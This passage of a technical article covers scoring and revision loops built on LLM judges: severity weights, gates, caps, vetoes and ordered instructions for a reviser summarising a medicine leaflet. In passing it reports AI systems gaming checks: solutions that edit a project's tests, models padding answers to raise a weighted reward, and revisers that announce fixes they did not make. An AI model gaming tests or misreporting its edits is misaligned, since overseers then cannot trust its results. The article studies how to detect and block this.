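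In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate certainty for each judgment separately. Their judge answers the same yes-or-no question about a text in six different wordings. If five answers are yes, the average is one sixth away from a full yes. The judgment's weight is the share of about 2,000 earlier judgments with known answers that were at least that far from the truth, so a judgment that changes with the wording counts for less.

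Using severity weights and taking the majority of six answers raised agreement with people's preferences between two responses by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points over equal weights, across three judges and five benchmarks. Some of the gain came from the majority vote. In the case with the largest gain, the majority vote alone raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, and adding the weights raised it to 75.9%.

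Penalties should reflect severity as well as certainty. Pan and colleagues note that format checks are usually clear-cut, while content is harder to judge. A program that weighted by certainty alone could therefore penalize a missing heading more than a wrong dose. Multiplying certainty by the severity weight corrects for this, but their experiments did not include severity, so the argument for multiplying the two rests on the arithmetic above.

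### Testing the choice of weights

No published scheme is clearly right, so a builder needs to know whether the choice matters. The table ranks four invented issues by probability times weight under the three schemes, with the Parliament's weights divided by 50.

| Issue | Severity | Probability | MQM | European Parliament | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is wrong | Critical | 50% | 12.5 (1st) | 15 (1st) | 2.5 (2nd) |
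| A warning is reversed | Critical | 15% | 3.75 (3rd) | 4.5 (2nd) | 0.75 (4th) |
| "Take with food" is missing | Major | 90% | 4.5 (2nd) | 2.7 (3rd) | 4.5 (1st) |
| Sentence 4 is too long | Minor | 95% | 0.95 (4th) | 0.95 (4th) | 0.95 (3rd) |

The dose error ranks first under both MQM's and the Parliament's weights, but the two sets of weights order the reversed warning and the missing instruction differently. The missing instruction is six times as likely to be a real error, so the reversed warning ranks above it only if a critical error weighs more than six times as much as a major one. That ratio is 5 in MQM, which puts the instruction ahead, and 10 in the Parliament's weights, which puts the warning ahead.

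To run this check on a real loop, a builder can save the labelled issues from a few hundred past drafts and recompute every total with several sets of weights, such as critical weights of 10, 25 and 50, without any model calls. The builder then counts how often changing the weights changes the winning draft, the decision to accept it, or the first few issues on the list. If almost nothing changes, the exact weights matter little. If some decisions change, a person who knows the subject should decide those cases without seeing the totals, and the builder can keep the weights that match those decisions most often. Resampling the drafts, as the translation researchers did with their passages, shows whether the same weights would still match best on a slightly different collection.

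### Evidence from scanned text

Nguyen and Zang ran one of the most direct tests of severity weights, using scanned text. The usual measure, the character error rate, is the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the text. They replaced the number of wrong characters with the sum of the characters' expected severities. Readers rated the damage in about 180 whole transcriptions in each of three languages. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the readers' ratings.

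| Measure | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error rate | .78 | .78 | .79 |
| Severity-weighted error rate | .89 | .87 | .76 |
| Three fixed weights (0.2, 0.6 and 1) | .86 | .84 | .78 |
| Plain rate, ignoring case, spaces and punctuation | .93 | .90 | .76 |

Severity weighting matched readers' judgments better than the plain error rate in English and Vietnamese, but not in Chinese. Ignoring case, spaces and punctuation worked as well or better, without a judge. This is itself a crude severity scheme, with a weight of 0 for cosmetic errors and 1 for all others. For a whole text, most of the benefit seems to come from not penalizing trivial errors, with finer grading of the rest adding little.

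The grading was more useful when two measures disagreed. Nguyen and Zang collected pairs of transcriptions that the plain and severity-weighted rates ranked in opposite orders. Readers chose the transcription with the better severity-weighted rate in 71% of the English pairs, 79% of the Vietnamese and 78% of the Chinese. The rate that ignores cosmetic differences matched their choices in 58%, 80% and 60%.

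Sorting by severity also helped to decide which errors to check first, which is closer to what a reviser needs. When the program sorted about 85 single errors in each language by severity, the top tenth of its list contained 81% to 92% of the damage in the readers' own top tenth. Sorting by each error's contribution to the plain error rate captured only 29% to 55%. But the readers had learned the same five-level scale as the judge, so these results show that the judge applied the scale much as people do, not that the scale measures what matters to someone who later relies on the text.

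### When new weights changed nothing

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from changing the weights in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The researchers kept the criteria and the judge's verdict on each one fixed, and changed only how the program combined the verdicts. They then measured how often people preferred the better-scoring of two responses.

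| How the program combined the verdicts | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple list with importance weights | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Simple list with a discount for overlap | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Hierarchy with a discount for overlap | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The discount, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), reduces the weight of criteria whose results are correlated, so that three versions of one complaint don't count three times. The hierarchy groups related criteria and combines them level by level. Neither helped consistently, and the largest gain over the simple list was 0.27 percentage points.

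But a model had already given each criterion in the simple list an importance from 1 to 5, so the experiment by Qian and colleagues compares one weighting with others. It can't show that using weights is no better than using none.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did include equal weights, again holding the criteria and verdicts fixed. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 percentage points across six benchmarks. The discount for overlap, which had no effect in Qian and colleagues' study, raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The two studies are consistent if any sensible weights help a little and replacing them with other sensible weights doesn't help further.

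The best method in that comparison had a model choose the more important of two criteria, for every pair and in both orders. A criterion chosen both times counted as a fixed number of times more important, and the program then found the weights that best fitted all the choices. If the fixed number is 3 and a model ranks a correct dose above storage advice, and both above avoiding repetition, the weights are .58, .28 and .14. This method raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. The researchers tuned two of its settings on each benchmark, which may overstate the gain, but accuracy was stable for any fixed number of 2 or more. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare the model may not know which criterion matters more. For a leaflet, a pharmacist could make the choices once, and every judge could use the resulting weights.

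Much of the remaining difference from the scanned-text results probably comes from the different kinds of test text. If one response meets every criterion that the other meets and a few more, it wins under any positive weights. Benchmarks of ordinary responses probably contain many such pairs, so changing the weights can change the winner only in the remaining pairs. Nguyen and Zang deliberately collected pairs on which the weighting changed the result. Draft A and Draft B are such a pair, because one is better on style and the other on the dose.

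A rubric assigns a weight to each criterion, such as "the summary is accurate", before the judge reads the text, while the judge of scanned text rates each error where it occurs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most important criterion can count only five times as much as the least important. At that ratio, Draft B, with eight minor faults, loses to a draft with the wrong dose.

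## Letting one serious error block a draft

If Draft A contains a wrong dose, it can still beat a Draft B that has enough minor faults, however heavily the program weights the wrong dose. This happens because penalty totals allow compensation, meaning that a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the term from multi-criteria decision theory. That theory also describes non-compensatory rules, under which a poor result on a critical criterion limits the overall result however good the rest is.

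### Five rules applied to the two drafts

The table applies five such rules to the leaflet summaries. The numerical limits are invented, and the error counts include only the errors left after merging and checking.

| Rule | How it works | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | A draft gets the lowest score that any judge gave it | 4 | 5 |
| Gate | A draft with a confirmed critical error scores 0, and any other draft keeps its mean score | 0 | 6.67 |
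| Cap | A draft with a confirmed critical error can score at most 5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Veto | One judge's report of a serious error rejects the draft | Rejected | Accepted |
| Strict ordering | The draft with fewer critical errors wins, then the one with fewer major errors, then the one with fewer minor errors | 1 critical, 0 major, 2 minor | 0 critical, 0 major, 5 minor |

Draft B wins under every rule, but under the lowest-score rule it wins by luck. If the style judge had given it a 3 instead of a 5, Draft A would have won. The rule treats a low score the same whether the reason is a wrong dose or a long sentence, so a harsh judge will often decide the result.

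Multiplying the scores is a milder way to punish a low one. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) is 6.60 for Draft A and 6.46 for Draft B, so Draft A still wins. The method worked better in *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots. When the researchers added up the scores, 2.4% of the top-ranked responses were critical failures, meaning they were in the bottom quarter for strategy or outcome, compared with none when they used the geometric mean or a gate. But that 2.4% was only 11 responses, and the definition of failure uses the same scores that the rules combine, which favours any rule that punishes low scores.

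A gate prevents good style from making up for a wrong dose, but it also hides progress. If a draft has two critical errors and the reviser corrects one, the score stays at 0, and a loop that compares scores may discard the better draft. Some gates are less strict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the total drops to zero if one essential criterion scores below half marks, or if two are only partly met.

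A cap limits how much a draft's strengths can compensate for a serious error but doesn't rule out compensation, so its level matters. A cap of 5 puts Draft A below Draft B. A cap of 7 would leave Draft A's score unchanged, and a loop with a pass mark of 7 would accept the draft with the doubled dose. The cap therefore has to be below the pass mark.

A veto can block a draft because of an error report that nobody has confirmed. The false report about the storage temperature would block Draft A even after the reviser corrected the dose.

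Strict ordering keeps Draft B ahead even if it has 500 minor faults, and even if the judge labels the dose error major instead of critical. It also ranks a draft higher when its critical errors fall from two to one. But it ranks an almost unreadable summary with 500 minor faults above a clear one with one major omission. A builder can avoid this by applying strict ordering only to critical errors and adding up penalties for everything else.

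### Gates and caps in two benchmarks

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine a gate and a cap with partial credit. Their benchmark has 100 programming tasks written by engineers who know the software. Each task has a list of weighted criteria. It may also have "blockers", which are criteria that a solution must meet, and gates, which are conditions that carry no weight, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. The score is

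- 0, if any gate fails
- min(weighted sum of the criteria, cap), if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- weighted sum of the criteria, otherwise

With a cap of 0.60, for example, a solution that earns 0.85 on its criteria but fails a blocker scores 0.60. If it also edits the project's tests, it scores 0.

Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit because pass-or-fail marking would have hidden most of the differences between models. Four of the seven models earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. It makes sense to keep a detailed score alongside the pass-or-fail gate in a revision loop for a similar reason, since most early drafts will fail something.

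Of 3,495 runs, 274 (7.8%) lost points to a cap and 80 (2.3%) scored zero because of a gate. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 3.7 points and the least affected model 1.1, and the ranking would have stayed the same. The effect on a single task could be much larger. Vrdoljak and colleagues give a task about cancelling queued jobs as the clearest case of a gate at work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run of that task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. Blocking rules may therefore matter little when comparing models but a great deal when deciding whether to release a particular draft.

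The benchmark also shows how to test a gate before relying on it. Every grader has to give full marks to the engineer's solution and zero to the unchanged code. For 35 tasks, the grader also has to accept a valid solution that works differently, and for 30 it has to reject a deliberate cheat. A dose gate needs the same kind of test, and should accept "one tablet every 24 hours" as well as "once a day".

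In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) call their most common scoring pattern "gate-and-score". One task is to write instructions for a machine that cuts a metal part. If the cutting tool would collide with anything or gouge the part, the score is 0. Otherwise, a program compares the finished surface with a reference:

score = 0.70 × share of surface within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2.0 mm

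The gate makes sense because a nearly perfect shape is worthless if the tool crashes while cutting it. But a gate can discard useful information. In another task, an agent had to turn a recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. It exported the music file but apparently not the other two, so it got 0 and nobody assessed the notes. A reviser that receives only that 0 can't tell what to fix, so a revision loop should also report which gate failed and list the other issues.

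Both benchmarks mostly use ordinary programs to apply these rules. Model judges carry less than 1% of the total weight in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and appear in 6.8% of the task types that Sun and colleagues analysed. When a gate needs a model, the model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about something visible, such as whether a game window has an "orange sun-like circle" in its top-left corner. The circle identifies the software that made the game. A dose gate could check whether the daily frequency in the summary matches the one in the leaflet, which is easier to judge reliably than whether the summary is safe.

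### A veto by four judges out of 14

The most direct evidence on vetoes comes from *Beyond Consensus*, the October 2025 study in which most judges recognised over 96% of valid outputs but caught under 25% of invalid ones. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged all of it as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

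Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected the most valid feedback, at 16.2%.

The researchers used each rule to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, then compared the estimate with the human labels. The table gives the largest error across the six models.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
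| Majority vote, with 9.7% of judgments missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after data repair | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after data repair | 2.8 |
| Statistical correction for each judge's bias | 1.2 |

Data repair meant matching misquoted feedback to the original and standardising the judges' labels, which cut the missing judgments to 3.5%. Majority voting improved so much because it required "valid" labels from eight judges, so every missing answer had counted against the feedback. The veto counted only objections, so missing answers hardly affected it. For the leaflet, counting only objections would be dangerous because the program would treat a missing answer from the fact judge as approval. If that judge returns nothing, the program should run it again.

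The researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best number of objections. A builder without labelled examples would have to guess, and could infer little from four out of 14 about the right number for a panel of three specialists. The statistical correction also needs labels, and had a 1.2-point error when calibrated on five of the six labelled sets. It estimates how often each judge recognises valid and invalid feedback, then works out the overall share that is valid. That share helps in choosing a model but can't show which piece of feedback is wrong.

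An estimate of how much feedback is valid can also be accurate even when many individual decisions are wrong. The four-judge veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, while majority voting caught 19.2%. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, the veto would catch 23 invalid pieces, miss 52, and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, so it would accept 935 pieces when 925 were valid, an error of one percentage point. For a medicine leaflet they don't cancel out, because rejecting a sound summary doesn't help a patient who reads a wrong one.

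Lowering the threshold to one objection would not have solved the problem either, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any of the 14 judges.

### The price of a veto

If each of n judges wrongly objects to a sound draft with probability q, and they do so independently, then

probability of at least one false objection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose any judge can block a draft by reporting a serious error. If three judges each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting one in a sound draft, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the draft is blocked is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With 14 judges at 4% each, it is 1 − 0.96¹⁴, or 43.5%. A larger panel can therefore block more sound drafts even if each judge is more accurate. Each false rejection also sends a sound draft back for revision, which may make it worse.

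Judges' errors are correlated, which changes these figures. In a simple model, all the judges make the same decision on a share r of drafts and decide independently on the rest, so r is the correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data, measured an average correlation of 0.36 across 21 judge configurations, with 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The table uses 0.36 as an example.

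| Veto rule | Each judge's false-objection rate | Sound drafts blocked if independent | If correlation is 0.36 | If judges always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 10% | 27.1% | 20.9% | 10% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 10% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 14 | 4% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 4% |
| Any 4 of 14 | 4% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4% |

When judges tend to raise false objections to the same drafts, a rule that lets any one judge block a draft wrongly blocks fewer drafts than it would if the judges erred independently. But a rule that requires several judges to object wrongly blocks more, because a second objection is then weaker confirmation of the first.

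The nine judges that Kohli tested were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors had been independent, at least one judge would have been wrong on about 97% of items, but the actual figure was 71%. In *Beyond Consensus*, the four-judge veto wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. If the judges had erred independently, each wrongly rejecting 4% of valid feedback, the veto would have wrongly rejected only 0.2%.

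When judges' reports are correlated, a one-judge veto blocks fewer sound drafts but also misses more real faults. If each of three judges has a 30% chance of reporting a hidden fault, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 66% when the judges are independent to 53% at a correlation of 0.36.

Specialist judges probably share fewer false objections than general ones because they check for different things, so a one-judge veto on a specialist panel may block nearly as many sound drafts as it would if the judges' errors were independent. A builder can avoid much of this by limiting which judges can veto. If only the fact judge can veto a draft over the dose, and it wrongly objects to 10% of sound drafts, the panel blocks only that 10%, whatever the other judges report.

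### Requiring evidence before a judge can overrule the majority

A judge's power can also depend on whether it can show evidence. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) illustrates why with a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. A model reasons that Qatar was the host, that Qatar's capital is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The conclusion follows from the previous step and the text reads well, so a single quality score may be high, but a search would show that the capital is Doha.

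Their method, evidence-locked selection, chooses between several answers to the same question. For questions that need documents, an answer counts as supported only if its exact words appear in the retrieved text. The program then works as follows:

1. It starts with the answer that most candidates gave.
2. It switches to the judge's preferred answer only if that answer is supported and the majority answer isn't.
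3. It uses a new, repaired answer only if that answer is supported and neither of the others is.

In the leaflet panel, two of the three judges prefer Draft A. Under a similar rule, the fact judge could overrule them by showing that "once a day" appears in the leaflet and "twice a day" does not. But if the leaflet contained "twice a day" anywhere else, such as in advice for another condition, Draft A's dose would count as supported and the majority would win. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Matching exact words also rejects correct paraphrases.

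They compared the rule with three simpler ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Every rule started from the same candidate answers. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Rule | Correct on 500 GSM8K questions | Lead of evidence-locked rule, in points | Correct on 300 HotpotQA questions | Lead of evidence-locked rule, in points |
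|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.6) | 15.3% | 2.0 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.6) | 15.3% | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.7) |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 1.4 (−0.2 to 3.0) | 15.7% | 1.7 (0.3 to 3.3) |
| Evidence-locked | 58.2% | | 17.3% | |

The gains are small. On HotpotQA, the lead over majority voting is six questions. That lead was significant under a stricter statistical test (p = 0.03), but the leads over the first candidate (p = 0.07) and the judge's choice (p = 0.06) were not.

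The GSM8K result provides little evidence about limiting a judge, because the judge's preference plays no part in choosing arithmetic answers. The program uses a separately derived and checked answer if it has one and the majority answer if not. The gain comes from a second, checked attempt at the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the rule and tested it once on 30 new HotpotQA questions. The judge's choice was right on 3, the first candidate on 4, the majority on 6 and the evidence-locked rule on 8. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This suggests that giving a weak judge less power can help, but with only 30 questions, the rule's lead over majority voting could easily be chance (p = 0.5).

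The models were also small. The candidate answers came from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained once, and the judge had 7 billion parameters. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, so limiting their power may help less.

### Gates as training rewards

The same researchers tried a gate as a reward for training a model, but accuracy on new questions was no better than with ordinary training. They scored each step of the model's reasoning on seven qualities, including logic and factual support. If the score for logic or factual support fell below 0.5, the step's reward was the lower of those two scores. Otherwise, it was a weighted average of all seven. In a follow-up test on 100 questions, removing any one quality changed the result by at most one question. Zhang and colleagues think the gate's benefit disappeared once the program reduced the scores to a single number. Their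 training runs were also too small and noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had more success with a different design. It trained models to answer medical questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Under the usual weighted sum, a model could make up for a missed emergency by adding easy advice. When told "My baby has a fever", one model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case, including one that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

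The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them. They also gave each group a failure clause that cancelled the group's points if the answer made a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. The smaller of their two models had scored 54.1 on the doctors' criteria before training. Training with the weighted sum reduced this to 26.0, and training with the groups reduced it to 36.8. Grouping therefore limited the drop, but the model still scored lower than before training. Another model scored the answers, so these results don't show how doctors would have rated them.

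One part of the study needed no training and applies directly to scoring drafts. The researchers deleted the key recommendation from answers to 300 medical cases. The weighted sum fell by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only paraphrased an answer. The score with groups and failure clauses fell by 2.2 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered the grouped score by 5.8. The failure clause seems to matter most when a draft adds something harmful that no criterion mentions, such as an invented instruction to double the dose in cold weather.

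### When to check and when to reject

A program can reject a draft outright when it can establish the fault with near certainty, as with a missing file or an edited test. Outright rejection also makes sense when there are many drafts. If a loop has eight summaries to choose from, discarding a sound one does little harm.

A model judge's report of a wrong dose should usually trigger a check against the leaflet before it blocks the draft. In the worked example from *Beyond Consensus*, 42 of the veto's 65 rejections were wrong. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a project page about the same study from the National University of Singapore, recommends treating an output as "suspect" when a few judges object. That recommendation fits a check better than an automatic rejection.

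Suppose any one of three judges can trigger a check, and the check dismisses 90% of false objections and confirms 90% of true ones. False rejections of sound drafts would fall from 27.1% to about 2.7%, but the share of hidden faults that the panel catches would also fall, from 66% to 59%. That is worthwhile for most texts, but for a medicine leaflet the extra missed faults may matter more than the extra work. In that case, a builder could require strong evidence to dismiss an objection, and hold the draft for a pharmacist if the check is inconclusive.

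The check should ask about the specific fault, because a judge may detect a problem and still leave it out of its overall verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on claims with mixed evidence. Xu told them to answer "conflicting" in such cases, but a panel of three still chose a side on 28 of 150 claims. Xu then asked individual judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them said yes for about two thirds of the mixed claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side, and for under 12% of the claims on which choosing a side had been correct. A judge that gave Draft A an 8 might likewise detect the wrong dose if the program asked it only to compare the two frequencies.

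## Giving the reviser its instructions in order of severity

A program can send the reviser Draft A's three remaining issues together, ranked by severity. It can also send the dosage error first and the two style issues in a later pass, or send only the issues above a chosen severity.

### Three ways to send the list

A ranked list takes one call and lets the reviser plan all its changes together, which helps when two issues affect the same sentence. Suppose the fact judge flags sentence 4 for omitting "take with food" and the style judge flags it as too long. A reviser that sees both critiques can split the sentence and add the instruction to one half. If it can't fix both issues, it can drop the lower-ranked one. But a language model reads the whole list before it writes anything, so putting an issue first doesn't guarantee that the reviser fixes it. The order may make no difference with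 three issues, though it probably matters more with thirty, when the reviser is likely to miss some.

In a staged loop, the reviser first corrects only the dose, and a judge checks the result against the leaflet. The reviser then fixes the style issues in a second pass. If something goes wrong, the builder knows which pass caused it. The main danger is that the style pass undoes the factual correction. Suppose the first pass produces "Take one tablet once a day, after a meal". To shorten the sentence, the reviser could change it to "Take one tablet after meals", which would lead many patients to take three tablets a day.

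To keep the style pass from changing protected facts, the program can send a list of them with the style issues and repeat the fact check afterwards. If a protected fact has changed, the program restores the draft from before the style pass. Doing the style pass first would also avoid the problem, but the reviser would then polish sentences that the factual correction might rewrite.

A threshold sends the reviser only serious issues. It leads to the fewest edits, which lowers the chance of damaging a good draft, and it keeps minor false critiques from reaching the reviser. Minor faults will mostly remain, since revisers tend to leave alone what the feedback doesn't mention. A threshold also depends more on correct labels than a ranked list does. If a judge labels a wrong dose as minor, a threshold drops the critique, while a ranked list still includes it near the bottom.

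The staged loop seems worth the extra calls for a medicine leaflet. A ranked list is probably enough for a blog post, and a threshold suits a draft that is already good.

### Instructions for Draft A

As a single ranked list, the instructions for Draft A could read:

1. Critical, sentence 2: replace "twice a day" with "once a day". The leaflet has "once a day".
2. Minor, sentence 4: split the sentence in two and keep every fact in it.
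3. Minor, sentence 5: remove the repeated word.
4. Change nothing else. Keep all other numbers, units, warnings and negations as they are, including the storage temperature in sentence 6.
5. If a minor change would alter the meaning, skip it.
6. For each issue, report the old wording and the new wording.

In a staged loop, the first pass would use items 1, 4 and 6. The second would use items 2 to 6, with "once a day" among the protected facts.

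The reviser's report in item 6 helps a program find each change, but it doesn't prove that the change happened. The annotator guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describe a "superficial fix", in which the model announces a correction but leaves the content unchanged. Models can also fail to act on a precise request. Jiang and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten a text by an exact number of words. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, had a median change of zero for requests between cutting ten words and adding twenty. An ordinary program can at least confirm that sentence 2 now contains "once a day" and no longer contains "twice a day".

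### An editor that fixes critical errors first

In MAATS, the translation system with one judge per MQM category, an editor model receives all the judges' reports. Wang and colleagues told it to resolve critical errors first, to follow the more severe report when two conflict, and otherwise to include every correction.

In tests on eleven language directions, with about 200 sentences in each, the panel reported about 4.5 times as many issues as a single model that reviewed and corrected its own translation once.

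Human annotators had already marked the errors in some of these translations. The table adds up the published counts for five categories.

| Model in every role | Human-marked errors found: single model | Human-marked errors found: panel | Reports that matched a human mark: single model | Reports that matched a human mark: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 70.2% | 44.6% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.5% | 61.5% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
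| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.9% | 55.6% | 39.9% | 34.5% |

The panels found many more of the real errors, but about two thirds to three quarters of their reports matched nothing that people had marked. (The 70.2% is probably too high, because the counts for the GPT-4o panel leave out 432 of the human-marked errors. If the panel missed all of those, the figure would be 62.4%.)

The false reports were most common in narrow categories. GPT-4o's judge for local conventions, such as date formats, made 34 reports that matched human marks and 2,681 that didn't. A judge with only one type of error to look for may report it even when it isn't there. The accuracy judge, which checks for errors such as a wrong dose, did better. With Claude 3 Haiku, it found 49% of the accuracy errors, compared with 40% for the single model, and about 67% of the reports from each matched human marks.

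Three professional translators then ranked English-to-Chinese translations without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred the panel's version.

| Model | Preferred to the single model's revision | Preferred to the unrevised translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 48.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.2% | 51.7% |

Only GPT-4o's panel had a clear lead. With the other two models, finding many more errors made little difference to which translation people preferred.

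We can't attribute any of these gains to fixing critical errors first, because no experiment in the main text or the appendices gives the editor the same reports in a different order. The panel also differed from the single model in its number of judges, the examples in its prompts and its use of a separate editor, and any of these could explain the improvement.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the editor did not follow the ranking closely. For the sentence "We provide links to where you can book the fare", the terminology judge reported a critical error because "fare" wasn't highlighted as a glossary term. The editor ignored this and used the Chinese for "flight ticket", which two judges had suggested when reporting minor errors. This improved the translation, but only because the critical label was mistaken.

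A builder who copies these prompts should also change the definition of severity. The accuracy judge's prompt defines a critical error as one that "inhibits comprehension". A patient can understand "twice a day" even when it is the wrong dose, so a judge following that definition could give the error a lower label. The editor's prompt mentions serious misinterpretation, but the judge has already assigned the label by then.

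### Severity labels and the choice of revisions

An older system, *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023), provides better evidence that the labels themselves help. Its judge, trained on errors that people had marked, gives the location, type and severity of each error in a text, and a second model revises the text.

The researchers tested how much each detail about an error helped the reviser, using about 17,000 translations in which the judge had found errors. For Chinese to English, giving the error's location improved the revised translations by 0.7 points on MetricX, an automatic quality score, compared with saying only that there was an error. Adding either the severity or the type improved the score further, and giving all three worked best. This is a reason to keep labels such as "critical" in the instructions for Draft A. The experiment didn't compare different orders of instructions.

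Specific feedback also helped keep revision from making good translations worse. For English to German, the average score fell from 83.1 to 78.9 when the prompt merely asked for a better translation, but rose from 83.1 to 83.5 when the prompt showed where the errors were.

A loop also has to decide whether to keep each revision. Xu and colleagues compared three rules. The first keeps every revision, and the second keeps a revision only if the judge scores it higher than the current draft. The third, simulated annealing, sometimes keeps a worse revision in the early rounds because it may lead to a better one later:

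probability of keeping a revision = min(1, e^((new score − old score) / (n × T)))

Here n is a constant, which the researchers set to 4. T, the "temperature", starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round, so the rule becomes stricter. If the score is simply minus the penalty points, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Effect of the revision | Kept in round 1 | Kept in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the penalty | 100% | 100% |
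| Adds a minor error (1 point) | 73% | 45% |
| Adds a major error (5 points) | 21% | 2% |
| Adds a critical error (25 points) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The severity weights therefore control how likely the loop is to accept a worse revision while searching for a better one. A 21% chance of keeping a new major error is too high for a medicine leaflet. A builder could reject every revision that adds a serious error and use the formula only when the new errors are minor.

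Professional translators compared the results after five rounds on English-to-German translations in which the judge had found errors. They preferred simulated annealing in 38% of cases and keeping every revision in 24%. When the other option was keeping only improvements, they preferred simulated annealing in 31% of cases and the other option in 22%. The rest were ties, so the extra search helped modestly.

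All three rules depend on which errors the judge detects. By character count, this judge found only 21% of the text that people had marked as wrong in German translations and 31% in English ones. If it misses the wrong dose, a revision that corrects the dose gets no credit for doing so, and a loop that stops when the judge finds no errors may leave it in the draft.

### Limiting what the reviser may change

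*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a more recent translation system that tries to prevent unnecessary edits with an "edit contract". Claude Opus 4.5 diagnoses the errors in a translation, quoting the faulty words and giving an exact replacement for each. A different model then corrects the critical errors first, then the major ones, then the minor ones, and must leave everything else unchanged. It also logs each change and the error it addresses.

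For Draft A, the faulty words would be "twice a day" and the replacement "once a day". An ordinary program could make a correction this exact without any risk of rewording the rest of the sentence.

Wang and Wu tested the system on about 5,000 passages from an online shop in each of six languages. The table gives COMET-22 scores, which rate a translation partly by comparing it with a human one. In the middle column, Claude Opus 4.5 found and corrected the errors. In the last column, it found them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them.

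| English into | No revision | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.39 | 89.38 | 89.93 |
| Chinese | 87.76 | 88.70 | 90.80 |
| Spanish | 83.01 | 89.59 | 90.93 |
| French | 87.19 | 90.83 | 90.81 |
| Italian | 87.36 | 91.25 | 91.05 |
| Japanese | 89.08 | 93.48 | 92.87 |

Wang and Wu conclude that separating the two jobs generally works better, with French as an exception. In their results, though, one model also did better with the jobs combined in Italian and Japanese. On a second metric, which doesn't use a human translation for comparison, revision lowered the scores in those two languages under both arrangements.

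The contract itself contributed little. When the diagnosis used a standard MQM prompt, the second model's revision raised the German score by 0.08 points. The gain rose to 0.18 with fuller error descriptions and the contract, and to 3.54 with the further addition of examples of the company's approved translations of similar passages. For Chinese, the three gains were 0.21, 1.10 and 3.04. The examples came from the same collection as the human translations used for scoring, so some of the improvement may come from matching the company's usual wording.

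These comparisons changed only the first model's prompt, but the instruction to take critical errors first was in the second model's, so they provide no evidence about the order. They do suggest that reference material matters more than the format of the instructions, so a leaflet reviser should probably receive the relevant passage of the leaflet with each factual issue.

### Cheap handling for minor issues and trials for major ones

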